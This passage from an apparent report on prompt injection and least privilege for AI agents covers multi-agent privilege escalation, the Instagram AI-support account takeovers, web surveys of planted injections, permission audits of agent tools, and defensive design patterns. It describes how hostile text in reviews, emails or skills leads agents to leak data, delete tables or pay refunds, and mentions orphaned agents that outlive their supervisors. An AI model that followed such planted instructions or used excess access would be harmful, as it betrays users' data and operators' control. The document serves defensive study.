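AppOmni's test might suggest that each additional agent brings additional permissions. What the second agent brought was tools. Let T_1 be the actions that the first agent's tools can perform, T_2 those of the second, and R_u the administrator's rights. An injection into the first agent alone could reach T_1 ∩ R_u. Once that agent could enlist the other, it could reach

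(T_1 ∪ T_2) ∩ R_u.

This is a larger set, and here it included changing records. But it can never extend beyond R_u, so agents running as the administrator can do only what the administrator can, however many there are. A single agent with both sets of tools would have been just as dangerous.

The second agent can add permissions, however, if it has its own identity. A ServiceNow agent that runs as an AI user has that account's roles, whoever started the session, and ServiceNow notes that customers can use this to give an agent elevated access. If the account's rights are R_s, an injection can reach (T_1 ∩ R_u) ∪ (T_2 ∩ R_s), which may include actions that neither the attacker nor the user could perform. The smart-home lock that opened at another agent's request worked the same way.

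Checks between agents can limit this. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes how the platform narrows the user's roles for a workflow, then narrows them further for each agent and sometimes for a tool. At each stage, it also checks whether the remaining roles permit the next call. An agent that runs as an AI user interrupts the narrowing because it receives all of that account's roles.

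The receiving agent is a poor substitute for such checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this kind of attack works only if the receiver treats the other agent's request as authorised. Developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives them a task, so a request from a hijacked agent usually looks as valid to the receiver as any other.

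In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 cases in which one agent passes work to another that an attacker controls, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could reach all 8,100 when the first agent handed over its own broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 when each handover granted only the permissions the subtask needed.

That reduction depends on the simulation's design. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the number of actions and told the system exactly what each subtask required, which real operators seldom know. They also work for a company that sells such controls. The more useful result is that the attacker could reach only what the subtask required, however large the environment was, whereas a shared credential becomes more dangerous with every system a company connects.

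It also appears easy to share the full credential by accident. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of these three popular toolkits for building agents limits delegated authority by default. MCP's authorisation rules did better because they tie each token to a particular server, but they don't require an agent to narrow its permissions when it delegates to another.

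Delegation can also let agents keep permissions that someone has tried to withdraw. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after an operator has shut down the agent that supervised them. If the software checks permissions only when a task begins, an agent deep in a long chain can keep using access that an administrator revoked hours earlier.

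## Real incidents and evidence from deployed agents

Public evidence of real attacks on deployed agents is much scarcer than research showing which attacks are possible. One well-documented case, a series of Instagram account takeovers in spring 2026, involved an AI support tool but may not have involved prompt injection.

### The Instagram account takeovers

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that helps people locked out of Instagram. Users could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that did not belong to the account, but it sent links to them anyway. Outsiders used the links to set new passwords on accounts they did not own. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof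 of identity.

According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach occurred on 17 April and was discovered about six weeks later, on 31 May. It affected 20,225 people, and Meta sent notices to users on 19 June. The flaw may be older than these dates suggest. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that Meta announced its AI support assistant in March, and cites a report by the news site 404 Media, based on messages in a Telegram group, that the flaw had existed for several months.

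News outlets reported the count differently. Whittaker (2026) writes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people of a compromise, while SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that roughly 20,000 "may have been hacked". Meta calls its figure of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound because the account owners may have made some of the logins it counted. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, 20,225 is also an upper bound, and it would leave out people whose passwords outsiders reset but whose accounts were protected by two-factor authentication.

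Anyone who took over an account could read its private messages, contact details and date of birth. Meta wrote that it did not know what, if anything, the intruders had read. According to SecurityWeek, the affected accounts included those of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Hackers reportedly sold many high-profile accounts. The flaw therefore led to privilege escalation and may also have led to data exfiltration.

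Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. It then required extra authentication on every account that might be affected. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

### Whether hackers tricked the chatbot

Whittaker writes that hackers "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot into giving them control of accounts. Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account.

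These accounts are compatible, because the press describes the conversation and Meta describes the software behind it. Meta has an interest in protecting the reputation of its AI products, but its explanation is specific, and it promised to repair the address check, not the model. The attackers also seem to have needed no clever wording, since SecurityWeek reports that they succeeded "simply by asking". "As intended" is still a generous description, because strangers used the tool to take over accounts, and Meta had let it start password resets without making sure that anything checked the address.

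Both explanations describe a confused deputy. If the press is right, the deputy was the chatbot, which used its power to start resets for people with no right to the accounts. If Meta is right, the deputy was the recovery software, which could issue a link for any account and sent it wherever the request specified. Hardy's compiler had the same flaw in how it handled file names. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* uses a narrow definition, which requires the agent to do something its own user is not allowed to do. The Instagram case meets that definition too, because the attacker was the user.

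This case is harder to classify as prompt injection because sending reset links was the tool's job. If Meta had told the model never to use an unregistered address and the attackers got it to ignore that rule, this would be direct injection under NIST's definition. Meta does not mention such a rule in its letter. OpenAI's narrower definition would exclude the case either way, because no third party planted any text.

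The most likely explanation is an authorisation failure that attackers reached through a chatbot. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would have had the same flaw. A more suspicious model might have refused some requests, but it could not have recognised a wrong address without seeing the right one. Two-factor authentication protected accounts whatever the chatbot did, because it was a separate limit that the tool could not remove.

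### Instructions hidden on live websites

The best evidence of prompt injection outside the laboratory comes from searches of the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Because many pages only discuss prompt injection, they reviewed the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Searches of two other databases, which catalogue internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

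The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose. One injection could have several.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
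| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections were not meant to harm an agent's user. Site operators had placed about 81% of those in Common Crawl on their own pages, in many cases apparently to hinder programs that copy web content. Comments and other contributions from visitors accounted for less than 2%. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted secrets. Another 157 injections, counted under disruption, were meant to make an agent run harmful commands, such as deleting a database. Theft and harmful commands together made up about 1% of the total.

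Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text did so 8% of the time. Some of the rates for other formats were low mainly because the pages were too long for certain models to process. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The experiment covered only summaries, so it did not measure how often the same text would make an agent misuse a tool.

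In April 2026, Google reported similar results from its own search of Common Crawl. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote businesses, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and the theft attempt Google published looked like a website author's experiment. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the absolute increase may be small.

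Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took the use of the same templates on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. Reuse alone is weak evidence of this, because people can easily copy a popular prank. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their data, most of which had nothing to do with theft.

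A search of public pages is also unlikely to find a targeted attack. Common Crawl does not contain private email, and it leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. The hostile text in the Copilot, Agentforce and Supabase demonstrations arrived through an email, a sales form and a support ticket, which a web crawler would not normally collect. A malicious site can show its injection only to particular AI agents, and searching for known English phrases misses other languages and unusual wording. The counts are therefore a minimum for the public web and are little help in estimating attacks on a particular company's agents.

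There is some evidence that criminals have a commercial interest in prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people on closed criminal forums develop, refine and advertise tools for indirect injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives prices from about $150 a month. However, Proofpoint sells protection against such threats, and the advertisements do not show that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

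The web searches found text that could affect an agent, and Proofpoint found people selling ways to produce it, but neither identified a victim. To confirm harm, an investigator would also need evidence that a particular agent read the text, followed it, and leaked data or changed something as a result.

### How much permission deployed agents hold

The agents in published demonstrations might have had unusually wide permissions. Several audits help check this. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined MCP servers that connect agents to databases, and *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined MCP servers of all kinds. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) and *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent.

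| Audit | Sample | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 254 database servers | Rights requested during setup, compared with operations in the code | 81.5% requested more than the code needed |
| Li and colleagues | 2,562 MCP servers | Sensitive functions in the code | 56% used network functions, 48% system functions and 24% file functions |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills | Tools the author declared, compared with what the skill could do | 59% of the 770 with a declaration understated their abilities |
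| Wu and colleagues | 68,312 skills | Actions taken, compared with what the user's request allowed and needed | 9.6% took at least one excessive action |

Ma and colleagues come closest to comparing the permissions that servers hold with the permissions they use. They sorted database rights into three levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database. Of the 254 servers, 47 explicitly requested full control, but 31 of those contained only code for reading and adding records. One server recommended a database superuser, an account with no restrictions, although its code only read three tables of metadata.

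The 81.5% could be too high, because it is based on setup instructions and a careful customer may grant less access. Some servers also run whatever query the model writes, so their code may not show everything they need to do. But the three levels miss a lot of excess access. A server that needs one table but can read all of them would count as correctly limited, although an attacker could use it to leak every table.

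Li and colleagues explain that MCP servers typically run directly on the user's machine with little or no isolation, so each can generally reach the user's files. Their scan found file functions in only 24% of servers. They did not compare the access servers had with the access they needed, but as a rough estimate, if the scan missed few servers with file functions, about three-quarters of the servers had access to files that their code never used.

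Skills have a similar problem, because each one runs with all the access the agent's session has. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills they sampled could run commands on the user's computer and that 13% could access credentials. A skill's author may list the tools it uses. Under the skills specification, this list approves those tools in advance but does not restrict the skill, and at least one major agent then uses them without asking the user for confirmation.

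This audit relied mainly on a language model to infer what each skill could do, and people were still reviewing the flagged skills. The researchers also left out the most popular and rarely used skills, so the percentages do not describe whole marketplaces. A skill that can run commands may have a legitimate need to do so. Only about one in twenty received a verdict suggesting malicious intent.

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. They generated plausible user requests, ran the skill on them, and then ran it again with a suspicious action removed. They counted an action as excessive if the request had not authorised it or if the task succeeded without it. This test is a practical approximation of T_q, Ji and colleagues' set of the actions a task needs. One skill was supposed to chart the user's working sessions from local records, but it also contained an instruction to send the report,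 network settings and traces of past commands to an outside Telegram account.

The test found excess in 6,590 skills, or 9.6%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 81.5% for database servers, because a server counted as having excess permission even if it never used that permission, whereas a skill failed only if it took an excessive action. The 9.6% is probably an underestimate, because the researchers ran only skills that an earlier stage had flagged and could not try every request.

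*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier research showing that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation for later calls, regardless of who makes them. On such a server, one person's request could run with another person's rights, even without any hostile text.

Ordinary software also often has more permissions than it needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) covers 789 serverless applications, which are programs that run on a cloud provider's machines only when needed. The median application held nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% held more than they needed. *OAuthHub* (2026) reports that 50 of 62 apps connected to Google accounts requested more data access than their descriptions seemed to require. Agent developers may therefore be no more careless than other developers. But an attacker normally needs a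 bug to make an ordinary program use its excess permissions, while a model that can choose its own tool calls may use them in response to text it reads.

### Why the record of harm is incomplete

When an agent misuses a permission it has, the logs may show nothing unusual. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a server that was meant only to produce reports but had a database account with administrative rights. Hostile text led it to delete a table of names and email addresses. The database's log recorded an administrative command from an authenticated account, just as it would have for a legitimate deletion. Somebody would eventually notice a missing table, but a leak is harder to notice because the original data stays where it was.

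The Instagram takeovers were easier to detect than most leaks because owners were likely to complain when their passwords stopped working. Even so, Meta discovered the attacks about six weeks after the start date given in Maine's listing. If an assistant copied one private letter to a stranger without notifying the user, the user might never find out.

Companies also have little reason to publicise incidents they do detect. The number of Instagram victims became known through filings with state authorities. If an agent breaks an internal rule or damages only its operator's own files, the operator may not have to notify anyone. Citing a report in The Information, a technology publication, Tangermann mentions another case at Meta, in which an in-house AI agent exposed sensitive user data to people who weren't authorised to see it.

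Some incidents, by contrast, get extra publicity because they make good stories. A chatbot that gives away the Obama White House's Instagram account is more newsworthy than a missing address check, and the label "AI hack" can attract attention even if an ordinary software bug was to blame. The audits may also favour alarming results, because Ma and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, propose a defence against the problem they measured.

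These biases make it impossible to calculate how often injections harm people who use agents. The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because many leaks would leave no obvious trace. The 81.5% figure measures how many database servers have excess permission, not how many have been attacked. To calculate a rate, researchers would need operators to publish how many tasks their agents handled and how many went wrong, including incidents that affected no customers. Even the Instagram case doesn't provide a rate, because Meta's letter gives the number of accounts affected but not the number of reset requests the tool handled.

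## How to design tools that limit the damage

An operator can limit the damage from a successful injection without knowing how often injections succeed. The basic rule dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the rule applies to a mistaken program as much as to a hostile one. The rule also leaves fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege.

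For an agent, applying this rule mostly means deciding what each tool accepts and what the software behind it will do.

### A support assistant with too much access

Suppose a shop has 50,000 customers and an AI support assistant that runs under a service account. The account can read every customer's record and change any order. The assistant can run any database query the model writes, pay a refund of any amount to any bank account, and email anyone. It also reads product reviews to answer questions about the goods.

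A malicious customer can type instructions into their own session, or a third party can put them in a review that the assistant reads while helping somebody else. At this stage, either attacker could get all 50,000 records if the injection worked.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss a similar chatbot for a furniture shop. They assume that it doesn't read reviews, so the main danger is the customer's own messages. Leaving reviews out is the easiest way to protect against the third party, but here the shop wants to keep them.

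### Tightening the tools

The shop first replaces the query tool with narrow functions, such as one that looks up an order by its number and another that changes a delivery address. The assistant can no longer delete a table or search all the records at once. But these functions limit only the kinds of action it can take, so an attacker could still have it fetch other people's records one at a time.

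Next, the server takes the customer's identity from the login session, and the functions stop accepting a customer number from the model. Quarkslab made the same change to its medical assistant. A malicious customer can now reach only their own record, which they could already see on the shop's website. The third party can still reach one record per hijacked session. If 400 customers ask about the reviewed product and the injection works every time, the third party gets 400 records.

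The shop then separates reading from writing. The assistant that answers questions keeps the lookup functions and the email tool, because customers like getting a copy of the answer. A second assistant handles changes and refunds. It starts when a customer presses a button, and it never reads reviews, so a review can no longer cause a refund. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends separate roles like these, including "Reader" and "Actuator".

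This separation fails if the first assistant writes notes that the second one reads, because the notes could contain the reviewer's instructions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that checking each agent's permissions separately misses this risk. It proposes counting an agent's permissions together with those of every agent it can influence. This method identifies risky designs but does not show that an attack would work. The shop can avoid the problem by having the first assistant pass on only an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list.

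The next change restricts where messages and money can go. The email tool no longer accepts an address, and the server sends every message to the address on the customer's account. Neither assistant may change that address, because an attacker could then redirect the mail. Refunds go back to the card used for the payment. The chat window also stops loading external images and links, because attackers could use them to leak data, as in the Copilot and Agentforce cases.

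The shop also makes permissions short-lived. When a customer asks about an order, the server issues a credential that covers that order and expires after ten minutes. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends this approach, in which software exchanges a task-wide token for narrower credentials that each cover one resource and action.

The server also has to check the permission at every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical support agent that relies on permission decisions saved at start-up. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling add-on uses those saved decisions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

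Short-lived permissions are awkward when the task changes partway through. If the customer asks about a second order, the context may already contain a hostile review when the server decides whether to extend access. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the context at this point, which is secure but erases the conversation from the agent's memory. It is easier for the shop to have the customer select the second order on a web page that the model doesn't control.

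The shop then caps refunds at $50 per customer per month. If every customer obtained the maximum, the shop would still lose $2.5 million a month, so it also limits the assistant to $2,000 in total refunds a day, or $60,000 over 30 days. However, an attacker who used up the daily limit would block honest customers' refunds until the next day.

Finally, an employee approves any refund above $50 and any change of email address. This restores some of the service that the earlier limits removed, but to get a large refund, an attacker must now deceive a person as well as the model. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of arrangement, which they called "separation of privilege", and compared it to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys.

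### What each change leaves within reach

OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The table shows what a successful injection could still do after each change, with earlier changes still in place.

| Change | Malicious customer in their own session | Third party in another customer's session |
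|---|---|---|
| None | Read all 50,000 records, change any order, pay any refund, email anyone | The same |
| Narrow functions | The same, but one record or order at a time | The same, but one record or order at a time |
| Identity set by the server | Read their own record, change their own orders, pay themselves any refund, email anyone | Read that customer's record, change their orders, pay any refund against them, email anyone |
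| Separate reading and writing | The same | Read that customer's record and email it to anyone |
| Fixed recipients and destinations | Get any refund on their own card, email only themselves | Show or email that customer misleading text |
| Short-lived permissions | The same, for one order at a time | The same, drawing on only one order |
| Spending caps | Get up to $50 a month in undeserved refunds | The same |
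| Human approval above the cap | Get more only by deceiving an employee too | The same |

Having the server set the customer's identity does more than any other measure to stop the malicious customer from obtaining data, but it does not stop the third party. The third party can still obtain other people's data until the shop fixes in advance where the data can be sent. A company that tested its assistant only by posing as a dishonest customer might therefore stop adding protections too early.

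A malicious customer can still get an undeserved refund by falsely saying that a $40 parcel never arrived, because the assistant has permission to pay, just as a human employee might. The shop could have the server check the courier's delivery record first, but some false claims would still get through.

An attacker might also get the assistant to falsely promise a $900 refund. Limits on tools can't prevent this, because the assistant can write the promise without using one. The shop doesn't pay automatically, but it may have to argue with the customer or explain a screenshot of the promise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat such "screenshot attacks" as a real risk to a company's reputation. The shop could reduce this risk by displaying refund decisions as fixed text from the server, clearly separate from the model's words.

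Misleading text from a third party may be the most serious remaining problem. A hijacked assistant could give a customer a fraudster's phone number, and the customer would probably trust it because it appeared in the shop's own chat. Permissions restrict only the software, so they cannot stop the customer from calling the number.

### A thousand attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

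1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.1% success rate, the chance is still about 63%. To keep it below 1%, the model would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. These figures probably overstate the chance for one persistent attacker, because the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that real attempts are not fully independent.

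Limiting which records the tools can reach reduces the damage at either success rate. With the original tools, a single success among the 1,000 attempts could expose 50,000 records. Once the server sets the customer's identity, a malicious customer who succeeds can see only their own record, however many times they try.

Better training is still useful once the limits are in place. Suppose 1,000 customers each try once to get a $50 refund they aren't owed. If better training cuts the share who succeed from 1% to 0.1%, the shop's expected loss falls from $500 to $50.

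Repeated attempts also give defenders a chance to notice an attack. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their text, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Limits in software make these attempts easier to find. If refunds are capped below $900, a request for $900 fails and leaves a log entry, whereas with the original tool it would have looked like any other refund.

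### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker way to decide whether a design needs more limits. Under this rule, published in October 2025, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

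The rule draws on a similar one for the Chromium browser and on Willison's lethal trifecta. It covers more than the trifecta because property C includes making changes, so it also applies to an agent that could delete a user's files without leaking them.

In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message containing a prompt injection. Its designers could remove its exposure to untrusted input (A) by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or remove its access to real private data (B), for instance by running it in a test environment. They could also restrict its ability to send messages (C) by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

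Letting an assistant write only to trusted recipients prevents the leak but not other attacks. Beurer-Kellner et al. note that a hijacked assistant could still ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or to ignore a security alert. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most severe consequences of injection. It says that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, and that the rule supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it.

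An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. It must not regain that ability later in the session, because the text from the web stays in its context.

The shop's question-answering assistant satisfies the rule once the destinations are fixed. It reads reviews and a private record, but it can't change anything or contact anyone except the customer. The refund assistant takes text from a possibly hostile customer, opens that customer's record and pays out money, so on a strict reading a person would have to supervise every refund. That seems excessive for refunds of up to $50. The rule is based only on what kinds of thing an agent can do, not on how much harm each one could cause, so it works better as a warning than as a complete design method.

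### Six design patterns

Willison took his rule about consequential actions from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who describe six design patterns for building an agent that follows it. The patterns rely on the system's structure instead of the model's ability to recognise an attack, but an agent built this way can no longer attempt arbitrary tasks.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text could still do |
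|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause the wrong listed action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted value, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
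| Dual LLM | A model with tools never reads untrusted text, and a second model without tools reads it | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the first action but not the wording of the answer |

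Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits in advance to reading the calendar and sending one email to the manager's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can alter the body of that email but can't add another tool call.

A fixed plan protects less when the planned tools are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent committed only to finding and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive. A fixed plan therefore works best with narrow tools and fixed destinations.

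In the dual LLM pattern, ordinary software connects a model that reads untrusted documents without access to tools and a model that can call tools. If the first model finds an address in a document, the software stores it under a label. The second model can use the label in a tool call without seeing the address, so the document's text never enters its context. However, if an attacker wrote the document, the tool call may still use an address the attacker chose.

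The shop could use map-reduce to deal with its remaining problem with reviews. A separate model would read each review and return only a star rating and a topic from a list. A hostile review could then distort its own rating but could not put a fraudster's telephone number into the chat. But the assistant could no longer tell customers what a reviewer wrote about a sofa's fabric.

The action-selector would protect the shop against false promises because the model would send customers no free text. The software would compare the customer's message with a list of expected requests, carry out the closest match, and return the result. Customers with an unforeseen request would get no help, which for many shops would defeat the purpose of having an AI assistant.

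Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications and often combine several. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They wrote this in June 2025, and the attack results from late 2026 give little reason to abandon that view.

### Official advice

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out the shop's assistant, because any customer record is arguably sensitive. Most companies probably won't go that far, but they could adopt the more specific measures, such as issuing credentials just before a high-impact action and forbidding agents to change their own privileges.

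The guidance suggests that several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. Using several agents may add less protection than expected, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. The agents would be more useful if they saw only the proposed action and the relevant records, not the text that prompted the request.

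The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also issued advice in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it recommends giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time, and says an agent is not ready for use if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC gave further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The NCSC recommended sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and told organisations to first ask how much autonomy a system needs. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

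OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. It lists "excessive agency" as a separate risk, which fits the distinction between hijacking a model and the model having powerful tools that can be misused. In February, the US agency NIST was still asking industry how to give agents minimum permissions, although it already recommended separate credentials for each agent.

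### What companies advise and what their products do

OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A payment system should enforce the payment threshold, and a code repository should block unsafe changes. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent can propose a bug fix but cannot merge it into the main code. If text in the repository leads the agent to disable a security test, the agent may waste time, but the change doesn't reach production.

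OpenAI also warns that permissions can grow after a company has approved them. A connector that only reads data today may gain a tool for changing it in the next update, so new tools should stay unavailable until somebody reviews them. This is advice to customers, and OpenAI's own products may not have these limits by default.

Existing products enforce some of the same limits by default. For example, ServiceNow has role masks, Supabase has narrower tokens, and Claude Desktop and Agentforce have confirmation steps.

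Users have to set up some other limits themselves. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* explains that OpenClaw, a popular agent program, can run each session's tools in an isolated container, but only if users switch this on. OpenClaw's documentation says that the container materially limits access to files and other programs but is not a perfect boundary. Sophos also describes nono, a tool for agents on a developer's own machine. It has the operating system enforce a list of allowed resources from the moment an agent starts.

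Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a program start with no access and receive permissions as it needs them. If somebody forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate request fails and a user soon complains. When access is allowed by default, a forgotten restriction doesn't stop the program working, so nobody may notice the gap until an attacker uses it. Vendors therefore have a good reason to switch sandboxes on by default, even if some users then switch them off.

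### Tasks that need private data and an outbound channel

These limits may make agents much less useful. The Record reports that David C highlighted one proposed solution whose author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Many tasks need private data and an outbound channel but don't need the model to control both freely. The shop's customers can still check an order and receive the answer by email, because the server chooses the record and the recipient. Other tasks can use the data and the channel at different times. For example, an agent can search the web before it opens private files.

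Limiting the damage is harder when a user asks an email assistant to answer a message with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant has to read a stranger's text, search private mail and send the result to that stranger. Fixing the recipient doesn't help, because the stranger is the correct recipient.

The user could approve the reply before it goes out, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker might have the assistant hide data in characters that don't appear on the screen. Software can remove such characters, but it can't easily judge whether a visible sentence reveals too much. OpenAI adds that even if the user approves the outgoing message, the agent could still disclose what it has read by another permitted route. A better limit is to have the user choose which messages the assistant may search, so that a bad reply can reveal only their contents. The objection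 is partly right for this task, since some risk remains unless the user gives up most of the convenience.

### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that works by clicking and typing has no narrow functions to restrict. Such agents may also be easier to hijack, as Claude Opus 4.6 was when it operated a graphical interface.

One solution is to enforce limits on web requests instead of clicks. ceLLMate, a research system described by Christodorescu and colleagues, does this for browser agents. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request to the website, and that request shows the intended action more clearly than the click does. The method needs information from the website's developers, and predicting the right limits from a user's instructions is still a research problem.

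Another solution is to limit which accounts the agent can use. Meta suggests running a research agent in a sandboxed browser that isn't signed in to any of the user's accounts. A malicious page could still waste the agent's time or give it false information, but it couldn't use the agent to read the user's email. This works well for research but not for tasks that require a signed-in account, such as paying a bill. For those, an attacker could do less damage if the agent used a separate account with few rights and a low spending limit instead of the user's own.

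### Approvals that people wave through

Human approval protects little if people approve everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may allow unsafe actions, though they do not measure how often this happens. They also consider it impractical for an agent that queries databases to ask the user about every step, because each question and each revised query adds more requests. With an assistant that runs commands on a computer, many users would also not understand what they were approving.

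Tools should request approval less often and give the reviewer enough information to judge each request. Suppose the shop receives 500 refund requests a day, and only the 2% that exceed $50 need approval. An employee then reviews ten requests a day and has time to compare each one with the order history and the courier's record. The approval screen should take these details from the shop's database, because a summary written by the model might repeat the attacker's false claims.

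The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise a hijacked agent could classify a harmful action as routine. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination, since they can tell little about what the agent is about to do from the name of a familiar service.

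Whether a payment needs a person's approval should depend on more than its size. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but renewing the subscription means entering a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A person should approve the renewal, while the agent can pay routine invoices without approval.

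## Tests of systems that enforce least privilege

The shop could choose its assistants' limits in advance because each had a narrow job. A general office agent may be asked to summarise email and later to pay an invoice, and nobody can write permissions by hand for every request. Since 2025, several research teams have built software that restricts an agent's actions as it works, and some report that no attack succeeded.

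The systems are easiest to compare on a single task. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's email and send the summary to their manager. One message contains hidden instructions to send the worker's salary letter to a stranger. The agent must read untrusted email and send a message to complete the task, so the employer can't prevent the attack by removing either ability.

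### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Kim and colleagues built Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), which works much like the dual LLM pattern. A trusted agent has all the worker's permissions but sees only labels in place of untrusted text, while an untrusted agent reads the text but by default has no tools. The untrusted agent would summarise the email, and the trusted agent would send the summary without reading it. The hidden instructions therefore reach only an agent that cannot send anything.

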